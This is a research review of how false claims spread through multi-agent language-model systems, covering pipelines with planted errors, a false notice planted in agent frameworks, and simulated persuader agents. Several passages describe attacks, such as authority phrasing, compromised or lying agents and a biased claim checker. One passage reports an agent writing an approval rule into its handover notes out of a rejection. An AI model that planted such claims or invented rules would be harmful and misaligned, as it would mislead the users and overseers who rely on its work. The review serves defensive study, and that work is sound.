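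Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, attribute the loss of uncertainty between agents to the format of the handover. A form field or a command to a tool has room for one value, so a near tie between two readings produces the same entry as a confident reading. The next agent may find the value implausible, but it cannot recover the other reading. Free text has room for a caveat, but Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that ordinary summarisers sometimes drop an "unverified" label from a claim, and that programs that compress an agent's memory often do.

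Summaries and notes can also change how general or how binding a statement is. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tests whether models' summaries broaden findings, for example by turning "the drug reduced symptoms", which describes one sample of patients, into the general claim "the drug reduces symptoms". *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the notes that a long-running agent writes for its successor when its context fills up. Some notes contained rules that the record contradicted, such as an approval requirement that the agent had made out of a rejection. Requirements can also be weakened. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a missing security approval that should stop a document from going out becomes a formality to complete afterwards.

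None of these steps gives a claim any new support. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues more generally that passing a claim through a tool can change what a system does without making the claim better justified. Agents can easily miss this. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a false premise about transcript checking circulated among agents as accepted fact.

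A reviewer at the end of the chain may look only at the conclusion. Becker and colleagues cite a test in which models reviewed an examiner's interpretation of file-access times on a computer. The interpretation relied on an unsupported premise about Windows 10's default settings. Most models confirmed the interpretation, although they had the information needed to object.

### A chain calculation

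The numbers in this example are invented. An agent that receives correct work adds an error 3% of the time, and an agent that receives wrong work corrects it 20% of the time. If e_k is the chance that the work is wrong after step k, then

e_k = 0.8 · e_(k−1) + 0.03 · (1 − e_(k−1)), with e_0 = 0

The chance of a wrong result is 3.0% after one step, 5.3% after two and 10.3% after six. The six-step figure falls to 3.6% if agents catch 80% of inherited errors and rises to 16.7% if they catch none.

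The calculation assumes that an agent's chance of making or catching an error doesn't depend on what earlier agents did. Copies of one model probably violate this assumption because they share blind spots. In the extreme case, if the next agent misses an error, every later agent misses it too. The six-step chain then ends with an error 14.0% of the time if the catch rate is 20%, and 5.8% of the time if it is 80%.

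It also assumes that errors are equally easy to catch at every step. Suppose the catch rate falls from 80% at the second step to 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% at the sixth. The chain's final output is then wrong 10.0% of the time. With the same rates in the opposite order, it is wrong 4.0% of the time, because a strong late check can remove errors from every earlier step. Late checks are valuable if they can still catch errors that have changed along the chain.

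### Figures that turn into prose

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied how false figures spread through a pipeline of agents that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes, a writer turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the researcher's step, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40%.

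In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is given as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer, who has no access to the filing, approves the analysis.

GPT-4o, also working without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures after the first step and 50.9% after the last. Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to the error changing form. Some figures may also have dropped out of the text, which would make them impossible to flag. In a separate run with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report.

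That run was part of a test of when to check. A program compared the pipeline's figures with the correct ones, either at all three handovers or only after the last agent. Checking at every handover left 16.2% of the false figures in the final report, compared with 58.4% for the single check at the end. No agent came after the end check to make corrections, so the comparison doesn't show how well a late check would work if somebody acted on it.

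The three handover checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. Singh and Pawar infer from this that errors become nearly irreversible once they are in prose. But only 24.6% of the false figures remained when the third check ran, so it flagged roughly four in ten of them. The checks also lowered the reports' quality score from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5, partly because agents often removed a false figure without inserting the right one.

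A handover can also cause errors by leaving out information. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 40 percentage points in pipelines where each stage reads only the previous stage's output. It compares handovers that list a problem's quantities with handovers that also state how those quantities are related.

Repeated rewriting can change a claim's meaning. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) had small models rewrite claims in five successive steps. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. Each step called for a "concise verified summary", but the model received nothing to verify the claim with. When the same model did all five steps, 62.7% of the claims kept their meaning. When a different model did each step, only 31.3% kept their meaning, and more than half of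 the loss occurred at one model's step. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) also found that distortion built up over repeated translation, and that less random wording and stricter prompts reduced it.

About 96% of Cao and Dou's claims kept their meaning when each model also received the claim's source and support status. These models had to return the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged them to copy it, and Cao and Dou did not test the parts of their method separately. An unsupported claim that arrives intact is still unsupported, so including the support status helps only if a later agent or user takes it into account.

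### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in each of six software frameworks for building teams of agents. The teams had three or four members, with roles such as planner, coder and reviewer. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain. LangGraph and CrewAI use a star, in which a central agent directs the others, and AutoGen and CAMEL use a mesh, in which all agents read a shared conversation.

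Xie and colleagues added a plausible but outdated notice to the standing instructions of the first agent to act, saying that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as adopting the notice if its output included or relied on it without rejecting it. Every agent adopted it in five frameworks, and 89.2% did in LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

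Where the notice started made a large difference in the two star frameworks. When it started with the central agent, all agents adopted it. When it started with a worker, the adoption rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Workers in a star read the central agent's messages but not one another's, so a worker's error reaches the other workers only if the central agent repeats it.

Near-universal adoption is less surprising than it sounds, because agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as ordinary messages, which rarely affected the team's final output on their own. With the network unchanged, adding a phrase that made the claim seem authoritative, such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", raised the success rate to between 85% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was between 32% and 52%.

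Xie and colleagues model the spread with a formula for s_i, the probability that agent i has adopted the claim:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π_j (1 − β · s_j(t))]

The product runs over the agents that agent i reads. Each adopter among them has a chance β of passing the claim on in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. In a mesh, where the fitted β is 0.37, a reader has a 37% chance of being converted in a given round if it reads one adopter and an 84% chance if it reads four. This is a simple contagion because contact with one adopter can be enough.

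The fitted δ was at most 0.025, which suggests that agents almost never recover. But Xie and colleagues fitted these values to the spread of a meaningless code word, which agents had no reason to reject, so the values describe copying better than belief.

The paper also proposes a warning rule that a small error should grow if βρ exceeds δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. This rule fails for a one-way chain, where ρ is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent. The code word still reached about 92% of agents in the chain. The rule can be useful only for networks with loops.

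Xie and colleagues say that corrections meet more resistance the later they come. They cite the average number of rounds of contaminated work that preceded interventions at steps 2, 4 and 6, which was 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 respectively. These averages measure how much work might need redoing, but they don't show whether agents resist the correction.

### Tracking individual claims

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* is a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence. It has three modes for the remaining claims. It can pass them on with a warning, check only those from central agents, or check them all.

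| Defence | Final output free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable output | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, warnings only | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, central agents checked | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

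The rise from 0.32 to at least 0.89 is therefore relative to self-review rather than to no defence. The figures are averages across three frameworks and three wordings of the false claim. Self-review handled bare claims fairly well, but it succeeded in about 6% of runs when the claim cited authority or a fake security emergency. The least resource-intensive form of claim tracking succeeded in about 86%.

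Detecting an error without blocking it did little to stop it. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that blocks false claims and returns messages for rewriting, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. A guardrail that blocked whole messages kept the error out of 79% of outputs, but only 11% were both error-free and usable.

The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, and a company may not have such a reliable reference for every claim. Also, if the program confirmed a false claim, it would send back any later correction for contradicting the record.

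### News rewritten by personas

In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested longer chains, in which GPT-4o rewrote each of ten short news articles 30 times. Each prompt gave it one of 21 personas, such as a young parent, a conservative religious leader or a medical expert. In some chains GPT-4o kept the same persona for every rewrite, and in others the persona varied at random.

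To measure distortion, a model called the auditor checked each version for the answers to ten factual questions. The misinformation index is the number of questions whose correct answers the auditor could no longer find there. Maurya and colleagues averaged the index over each chain and called an average of up to 1 a "factual error", up to 3 a "lie" and anything higher "propaganda". 66 of 210 same-persona chains and 179 of 210 mixed chains reached "propaganda". Expert and neutral personas preserved the most facts.

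These labels exaggerate what the index can show. An article that leaves out four facts scores the same as one that falsifies four, so a short, accurate summary could count as propaganda. Some prompts also required a slant, such as the left-wing persona's instruction to emphasise inequality and corporate exploitation. For comparison, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a rerun of a telephone-game experiment in which agents were told to relay the message, with no instructions about accuracy.

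The auditor may also have been unreliable. In some mixed chains the index rose to 5 and then fell to 1 or 0, although each agent saw only the previous version and could not look up the missing facts. Either the model guessed those facts correctly or the auditor had overlooked them. Maurya and colleagues assumed a perfect auditor and list this as a limitation. The results show that repeated rewriting loses facts, but not how much of the loss is misinformation.

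### False memories after a conversation

When an agent stores a summary of a conversation, that summary can become a relayed message. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first alone, then again after a scripted group had argued for a wrong answer. The group was either ordinary peers or agents with assigned roles, such as an expert who endorses the error and a doubter who gives in. In the memory conditions, the software condensed the conversation into a short summary of beliefs, and the model answered later with only that summary.

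Ordinary peers overturned 27.4% of GPT-5's correct answers during the conversation, but only 3.0% after it was condensed into memory. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell slightly, from 53.3% to 49.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 61.7% to 85.1%. So condensing a conversation can remove most of its influence or strengthen it, depending on the model.

The memory results for groups with assigned roles are less reliable. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost 1.7% of its correct answers but got 39.3% of all questions wrong. Working alone, it had got 17.6% wrong, so losing 1.7% of its correct answers could raise its error rate to at most about 19%. Several other models' figures conflict in the same way.

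The study also tested defences. A prompt telling GPT-4o to settle on its own answer first, and to justify any change, reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned under the influence of ordinary peers from 46.0% to 17.8%. Telling it to examine the speakers' motives and tactics reduced the share to 26.5%.

Xu and colleagues also trained a Llama model on examples of resisting false claims. A group with assigned roles could overturn 99.5% of the model's correct answers before this training and 18.2% after it. But the trained model also abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the group agreed with them. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1%, while the group with assigned roles still overturned only 21.5%. This last test used only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own, so it doesn't show how often the model accepted a correction when it was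 wrong.

### One false witness

In most of these experiments, at least one agent knew the answer or could have looked it up. But in *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a problem that none could solve alone. Each agent saw part of a story in which people moved an object between containers, and the group had to work out where it ended up. The agents exchanged testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted. The tests covered 120 stories, with groups running GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

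Two agents in each story knew about the last move. When both were honest, a majority of the other agents found the right location in 72.5% of runs. When one of the two lied, this fell to 14.2%. In about half of the failures, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest the agents did not agree on any location. Most of the drop occurred when agents first read the testimony. Discussion then helped honest groups find the right location and led deceived groups further towards the false one.

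Up to 70.7% of the other agents' statements supported the false location, compared with 25.4% for the honest witness's. The lie always presented an earlier location as the most recent one, for example by adding a move after the real last one. An agent that trusted both witnesses would reasonably side with the one who claimed to have later information, so the result doesn't show that false claims are generally more persuasive.

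Agents also passed the lie on. Among agents that relied on only one of the two accounts in the last round, the false account was on average 2.7 steps from its original source, compared with 1.3 for the true one. In another test, with GPT-5.5, the witness left before the discussion began. When the witness had given no useful testimony, the others found the truth in 93 of 120 runs, so they had enough evidence without it. When it had given false testimony, they found the truth in only 37.

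Yan and colleagues then added three observers who had seen none of the events. When the observers joined the discussion, 90% fewer groups reached a majority for the false location, but fewer also reached one for the true location. The observers traced claims back to the original testimony but could not tell which witness was lying, so more groups ended undecided.

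## Simulations of persuasion across networks of agents

In most of the debates and pipelines described so far, a few agents either all read the same messages or each read only the previous agent's output. In a larger network, each agent reads a different selection of posts, and a persuader's claim can reach it through another agent that has no instructions to persuade. In a simulation, researchers can record these routes and compare them with changes in each agent's stance.

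### A simulated feed, round by round

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports 4,400 runs of a simulated social network. Each run concerns one policy statement, such as "The sale of new gas-powered vehicles should be banned by 2035". One persuader argues for the statement, and in half the runs a second persuader argues against it. The runs cover every combination of these two set-ups, 55 statements, five networks, two random seeds and four now-old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The networks copy the structure of small Twitter follower networks, and the supporting persuader takes the place of the most-followed member.

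Each run lasts ten rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The persuaders read their feeds, plan and act, usually by posting or commenting.
2. The software freezes the posts. The other agents read their feeds and act at the same time, so they can't respond to one another until the next round.
3. Each ordinary agent answers the seven-option question that gives its stance score. The prompt lists posts the agent has seen and its own recent actions.
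4. The software records who saw which post, and whether it came directly from a persuader or through another agent.

Posts from accounts an agent follows can always enter its feed, and any other post has a 30% chance. The network's shape therefore only partly limits what an agent reads.

An agent's position in the network also set its starting stance. With one persuader, the closest agent started at 0.9 and the farthest at 0.1. With two persuaders, the software divided an agent's closeness to the supporter by its total closeness to both, so an agent with a closeness of 0.03 to the supporter and 0.01 to the other persuader started at 0.75. The software then described the stance in words in the agent's instructions.

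The wording of the agents' instructions made a lone persuader's job easier. In the one-persuader runs, agents with the lowest scores were told that they had "no strong opinion yet" and were open to other perspectives. No agent started with an instruction to disagree. According to the paper, the instructions also followed each agent's current score. If the software did update them every round, a small measured shift would have entered the agent's next instructions, which could make the shift last.

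### One persuader or two

With one persuader, average stances generally moved toward the persuader and away from the model's own leaning, which the researchers had measured without any posts or assigned stance. The stances of 53.4% of GPT-4o agents rose by at least 0.10 and ended on the supporting side. With two persuaders, average stances ended much closer to the model's own leaning, and 25.5% of GPT-4o agents ended on the opposing side, compared with 4.5% with one persuader.

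Agents therefore still moved from where they started when a second persuader opposed the first. The second persuader seems to have cancelled much of the first one's effect, leaving agents to move toward the model's default. Yazici and colleagues found a similar drift in networks, where groups moved toward a position that depended on the topic. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* reports a similar pattern in pairs of agents. Their opinions usually converged on one point for each topic, mostly in the first round of discussion, and agents that began farther from that point moved more.

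Agents also wavered more with two persuaders. In those runs, 57.8% of GPT-4o agents started neutral and then reversed direction at least twice, about three times the share with one persuader. Part of this increase comes from the set-up, because starting stances clustered around 0.5 in the two-persuader runs. The experiment had no runs without a persuader, so it can't show how much agents would have wavered or drifted just from reading one another.

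A lone persuader always argued for the statement, so a general tendency to agree could be mistaken for persuasion. Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, found such a tendency in multi-round debates, where groups consistently moved toward agreement with the statement under discussion. Agents accepted agreeing views more readily than disagreeing ones. The study's preprint, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), counts an agent as accepting a view if the agent's opinion moves one step toward that view. Agents running a Mistral model were reluctant to accept even mild disagreement, while Llama agents accepted most views, whether agreeing or disagreeing.

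Presenting the statement negatively barely changed these acceptance rates, so whoever words the statement may have an advantage with a model like Mistral. Cau and Pansanella also found that agents often made fallacious arguments and that these, especially fallacies of relevance and credibility, changed other agents' opinions.

A small test in *Belief Cascades* suggests that a tendency to agree doesn't explain most of the paper's results. The test reversed the opening post's stance on four statements but kept the network and the agents the same. With two persuaders, this shifted GPT-4o's average change between the first and last rounds from +0.043 to −0.085, and GPT-4.1's from +0.093 to −0.141. With one persuader, GPT-4.1's change also reversed, but GPT-4o's only shrank, from +0.056 to +0.008, which the paper attributes to a strong leaning in the model.

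### A dense network had opposite effects

In one of the five networks, 65% of all possible links between members exist, compared with 10% to 26% in the other four. The table gives the share of agents whose stance moved toward the supporting persuader by at least 0.10:

| Model | One persuader, dense network | One persuader, sparser networks | Two persuaders, dense network | Two persuaders, sparser networks |
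|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 73.9% | 64.4% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4% | 70.2% | 48.6% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 68.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% |

Fewer agents moved toward a lone persuader in the dense network, but when two persuaders competed, more agents there moved toward the supporter. *Belief Cascades* suggests that in a dense network, peers' messages outweigh a lone persuader's, but the many links reinforce whichever side takes the lead when two persuaders compete.

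The one-persuader result may have a simpler explanation. Nearly every agent in the dense network was close to the persuader and so started out somewhat or strongly in agreement. An agent that starts at 0.95 cannot rise by 0.10, however persuasive the posts are. To separate the effect of density from that of starting stances, the researchers would have to assign those stances at random, which they leave to future work.

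This ceiling doesn't explain the two-persuader result, because those stances started around the middle. But only one network was dense, and it may have differed from the others in ways besides density.

### Direct and relayed exposure

To estimate how much each route contributed, the researchers counted the persuader's posts that an agent saw directly in each round and, separately, the persuader's content that reached it through another agent currently on the persuader's side. They fitted a linear model that predicts the change in an agent's stance from these two counts. Each coefficient gives the change associated with one more exposure by that route.

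With two persuaders, one supporter and one opponent, direct exposure moved agents' stances in the expected direction for all four models. Each additional post from the supporter was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, and each additional post from the opponent with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. An agent saw about 50 posts from each side during a run. By the paper's estimate, the supporter's posts added up to a rise of 0.16 to 0.26, and the opponent's to a fall of 0.22 to 0.32.

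Relayed posts had a smaller association than direct posts, except in Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the two were equal. Each relayed exposure to the opponent's position was associated with a fall of 0.0004 to 0.0053, or 0.015 to 0.053 over a run. Relayed support had a clear positive association in only two of the four models. Apparently, an agent with no instruction to persuade can still pass on some of a persuader's influence.

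These are associations rather than randomised effects. An agent that is already changing its mind may follow different accounts or comment on different posts, which changes what it sees next. The direct associations persisted when the researchers controlled for agent, round, network, topic and previous stance. The association for relayed opposition was no longer significant after they controlled for network and topic, and became significant again only when they added previous stance.

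With one persuader, neither kind of exposure was consistently associated with stance. Many agents moved toward the persuader's position, but those that had read more of its posts did not consistently move further. One early post may have been enough to move them, or exposure may have varied too little between agents for the statistical model to detect an effect. The agents' instructions and the language model's own leaning could also have produced some of the movement.

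### Shifts that agents did not state

Agents rarely said in their posts that their stances had moved. Ordinary agents stated a reversal of view in only 0.18% of their messages and a hardening in 0.11%, while 12.4% showed some softening. Imitation was easier to see, since 94.0% of their messages in the second and third rounds used a persuasion technique that a persuader had already used, such as appealing to what others think.

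The gap is partly due to how small a shift the analysis counts. A stance counts as moved once it changes by 0.10, about half a step on the seven-option scale, and an agent that goes from "neutral" to "lean to agree" has no reversal to announce. Agents also had no particular reason to report their views, since they were instructed to react to a feed. The result shows that a monitor can't rely on agents to announce their shifts, though it's unclear whether the unstated shifts mattered, because there was no test of what the agents did next.

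The persuaders' plans also did not fully predict their messages. Each persuader wrote a plan before its message, and a classifier labelled the techniques in both. Only 72.7% of the planned techniques appeared in the messages. Appeals to what others think appeared in 84.8% of plans but 49.6% of messages.

### Different models and different job titles

Every agent in a *Belief Cascades* run used the same model. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents use different models. They ran 2,560 simulations with 48 agents each, using a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 14 versions of similar size that other developers had fine-tuned for fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. The agents judged 20 medical statements, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma", to be correct, incorrect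 or neither. In each of ten rounds, an agent saw its neighbours' job titles and how many neighbours held each view, but not their arguments.

The researchers measured consensus as the share of agents that held the most common view:

| Group | Change in consensus over ten rounds (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One general model, one job title | −1 |
| One general model, random job titles | +3 to +4 |
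| General and specialist models, random job titles | +17 to +19 |

Giving each specialist a job title that matched its training made no detectable difference. Job titles did make copies of the general model change their answers more often, but the copies tended to change back.

Groups with specialists could move further toward agreement because they started at about 70% consensus. Copies that shared one job title always started in complete agreement, as did 65% of the groups with random titles. The comparison therefore doesn't show that specialists are especially persuasive, though it does show that giving copies of one model different job titles adds little diversity of opinion. A "physician", a "chemist" and a "mathematician" that all run on one model may give a user little more than one opinion.

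Savcisens and colleagues compared random networks with clustered ones. The network's structure changed the size of some effects but never their direction. A simple model that used only an agent's current view and the share of the whole group holding each view reproduced the path of consensus well. Using the neighbours' views instead of the group's gave slightly worse results. This may depend on the agents exchanging only a tally of views, which leaves out everything a persuader could say. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so greater consensus was not necessarily an improvement.

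### How much weight agents give themselves

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, controlled directly how much each agent listened to others. Seven agents judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true (0) or false (1), and each gave a confidence p between 0 and 1. A formula then combined an agent's own answer y_i with its neighbours' answers:

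s_i = [α · p_i · y_i + (1 − α) · Σ_j p_j · y_j] / [α · p_i + (1 − α) · Σ_j p_j]

The agent's new answer was "false" if s_i was at least 0.5. The self-weight α ranged from 0 (only the neighbours' answers count) to 1 (only the agent's own answer counts).

A self-weight (α) of 0.75 usually gave the best accuracy. When every GPT-4o agent could read all the others, accuracy was 74% at α = 0, 85% at 0.75 and 80% at 1. When the agents formed a ring and each read only two neighbours, it was 70%, 79% and 78%. The fully connected groups also agreed sooner, after 3.4 rounds on average at α = 0.75, compared with 5.1 in the ring. Accuracy varied enough between runs that gaps of a few points may not be meaningful.

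The same α gives agents different levels of independence in different networks. Suppose all agents are equally confident and α is 0.75. In the ring, two dissenting neighbours have a combined weight of 0.5 against the agent's 0.75, so they can never overturn its answer. In the fully connected group, five dissenters out of six can. Comparing the two networks at the same α therefore varies the agents' independence as well as the network's structure.

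Even at α = 1, where the formula gave neighbours no weight, the groups that became unanimous did so within about three to five rounds. The agents read their neighbours' reports before stating each new answer, so the text itself probably influenced them despite the formula.

Densely connected groups were more accurate on average, but when agents had many neighbours and a low self-weight, these groups more often settled on wrong answers with high confidence. Han and colleagues call these "wrong-but-sure" cascades.

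In another arrangement, six agents reported to a central one. A GPT-4o centre was right 82% of the time when the six were a mix of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and a GPT-3.5 centre was right 77% of the time with a similar mix. The centre agreed more often with agents running its own model, even when the others were more accurate. Han and colleagues see this as a bias toward familiar reasoning, but copies of one model would agree more often even if they never read each other's answers.

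### Which agents become central

A developer often chooses the central agent, but one can also emerge when agents pick their own contacts. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) simulates a network that grows from four agents over 100 steps. An agent seeking a connection writes a pitch, and the recipient decides how much communication to grant. Each agent holds one of five pieces of evidence, so it needs the others to answer the question.

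Within a model family, larger or newer models usually became more influential, that is, they sent more communication relative to what they received. Role instructions could reverse this. "Explainers" generally became more influential than "Verifiers", even when the Verifiers ran a stronger Gemini model. The prompt probably contributed, because it told agents to judge reliability by how persuasive, representative and confident a pitch was, and explaining can meet that standard more easily than checking. The software also offered agents from already prominent groups as contacts more often, so early advantages could grow.

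The researchers then froze the networks and let the agents communicate for five more rounds. False claims and true evidence both reached more of the network when they came from central agents than from peripheral ones. The share of correct answers rose over the rounds when reliable agents were central, but errors spread when less reliable agents were. The paper presents these results only as plots, and the text contradicts the caption about what each plot compares, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

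Reducing communication from Explainers to Verifiers modestly improved truthfulness when the Explainers were less reliable, and lowered it when they were more reliable. A developer who wants to limit a central agent's influence therefore needs to know whether that agent is usually right.

Roles mattered more here than in Savcisens and colleagues' simulations, perhaps because they also shaped what agents wrote and whom others chose to hear. In those simulations, job titles appeared only beside a count of views and had little effect on consensus. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* examines how networks in which agents choose their contacts can also divide into opposing camps.

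### Factual errors with and without an attacker

In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) used more recent models, namely GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions and read one another's responses for five rounds. The software split each response into separate claims and checked them. It then divided the rate of false claims in the last round by the rate in the first, so a result above 1 means the rate rose.

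Without an attack, the ratio was 0.94, so conversation alone did not make errors multiply in these groups. The ratio rose most, to 1.45, when the attacker biased the claim checker toward accepting falsehoods. It rose to 1.28 when one agent inserted false claims at the start, and to 1.12 when two compromised agents made matching false claims.

Under attack, the network's shape made a difference:

| Network | False claims | Growth of errors | Average cascade size |
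|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 1.18 | 2.1 |
| Everyone connected | 12.6% | 1.37 | 4.8 |
| A few highly connected agents | 13.9% | 1.45 | 5.6 |

Jamshidi also estimated a reproduction number, a measure borrowed from epidemiology. Errors should die out when this number is below 1, but they grew both in the ring, where it was 0.86, and under the attack by two agents, where it was 0.81. A value below 1 therefore did not mean that a group was safe, though the number may help rank networks by risk.

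The paper's defence gives less weight to agents with more false claims, checks claims against an outside source, and temporarily excludes agents whose error rate exceeds a threshold. Under attack, the defence reduced false claims from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. The outside check alone reduced false claims to 8.9%, which was most of the reduction. A stricter threshold reduced them to 6.1%, but it excluded about two of the six agents and lowered accuracy to 84.1%.

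The defence used about 10% more tokens than an undefended group. Its exact benefit is uncertain because the paper's figures are sometimes inconsistent. For example, the rate of false claims without an attack or a defence is 1.8% in one table and 0.6% in another. If the checker that guided the defence also scored the results, part of the measured improvement would come from using the same checker for both.

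### From policy talk to tasks

The agents in *Belief Cascades* only exchanged opinions. They had no task or tools, and being wrong had no consequences. An agent that orders parts or writes code has access to evidence that can contradict its peers, such as a database record or a failed test, though perhaps nobody will ask it to check.

Some findings seem likely to carry over to factual work. An agent can relay a claim without being told to promote it, whether the claim concerns a carbon tax or a sales figure. A model's default leaning should also matter, since an opposing persuader could bring a misled group back to the truth only if that default is correct.

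The sizes of the shifts are much less likely to hold in real work. A rise of 0.10 in agreement with a policy statement is weak evidence of how often an agent would place a wrong order, and Geng and colleagues found that stated answers and actions can change by quite different amounts. The simulations by Savcisens and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Jamshidi come closer to real work because the claims in them can be true or false, but their agents answered questions without acting on the answers.

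It is also hard to tell how much of a simulated result comes from the model and how much from the set-up. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers need to run different models under the same protocol and compare how well several formal opinion models fit each one. In such a test for agents that do tasks, researchers could place a false sales figure in a feed, randomly assign agents to see it directly or through a peer, and count the wrong orders that follow.

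## Experiments on whether a false belief outlives its source

In nearly all the experiments so far, the persuader or the false document was still present when the researchers took their last measurement. A company that discovers a faulty agent can switch it off, so it needs to know whether the other agents will then return to true beliefs. Banerjee and Moghaddas studied groups in which agents know only how many of their peers believe a claim. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups whose agents also publish and search for articles.

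### How many endorsers an agent needs

Banerjee and Moghaddas gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, a forecast such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston". The prompt said that k of the agent's 10 peers had accepted the forecast and that the others had not weighed in. The agent had to answer with one word, ADOPT or DECLINE. The researchers read the model's internal scores for the two words, ℓ_A and ℓ_D, and turned the difference into a probability:

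p_adopt(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_A − ℓ_D))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Repeating the question for every k from 0 to 10 gave an S-shaped adoption curve. The first few endorsers barely change the probability, the next few raise it steeply, and then the curve levels off. The adoption threshold, where the curve crosses one half, can fall between two whole numbers.

For a plausible forecast, the threshold was 3 peers when they were professional meteorologists and 9.4 when they were "people known for spreading rumors", so one expert counted for about as much as three rumour-spreaders. In this respect, the agent behaved more as if it were weighing evidence than applying a fixed threshold.

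Agents needed more endorsers before they adopted a less plausible forecast. For Mistral 7B, the second model tested, the threshold was 2.1 endorsers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The threshold also depended on the agent's assigned character. A credulous character adopted a claim after one endorsement, while a highly sceptical one declined even when all ten peers had accepted it. The effects of the claim, the source and the character were mostly additive. In the Qwen model, a formula in which each shifts the threshold by a fixed amount explained 92% of the variation across 27 combinations.

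The standard instructions described the agent as tending to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. Some of the threshold behaviour may therefore come from agents following these instructions.

The researchers then placed 30 agents on a network and made a few of them believers. At each step, the software calculated the share of an undecided agent's neighbours who believed the forecast, expressed it as a number out of ten, and asked the model again. The forecast reached an average of 67% of agents on a clustered network and 43% on a random network with the same number of links. Centola and Macy's theory predicts this difference for claims that need several endorsers. The difference also appeared with Mistral (83% against 65%) and with forecasts of commuting times (62% against 48%).

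The comparison used a forecast of 36°C, which was neither plausible enough to spread everywhere nor implausible enough to die out. At that level of plausibility, the same claim could take over the group in one run and stall in the next, so the averages combine very different outcomes.

### Why a consensus can lock in

Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a retention curve to find out when agents give up a belief. They told an agent in a prompt that it currently believed a forecast, that k of its 10 peers still accepted it, and that the others had dropped it. The agent had to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. When all 10 peers still accepted the forecast, the agent almost always kept it.

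A simplified example shows why the difference between adopting and keeping a belief matters. Suppose each agent sees what all the others believe, adopts a claim when at least 70% of them believe it, and gives it up only when fewer than 30% still do. In a group of non-believers, persuaders must make up 70% of the members before anyone joins them. Once everyone believes the claim, the belief persists even if the persuaders stop persuading. Breaking the consensus requires turning more than 70% of the group against the claim. If agents used the 70% threshold for both decisions, turning just over 30% would be enough. A threshold alone therefore produces some lock-in, and a reluctance to abandon beliefs strengthens it.

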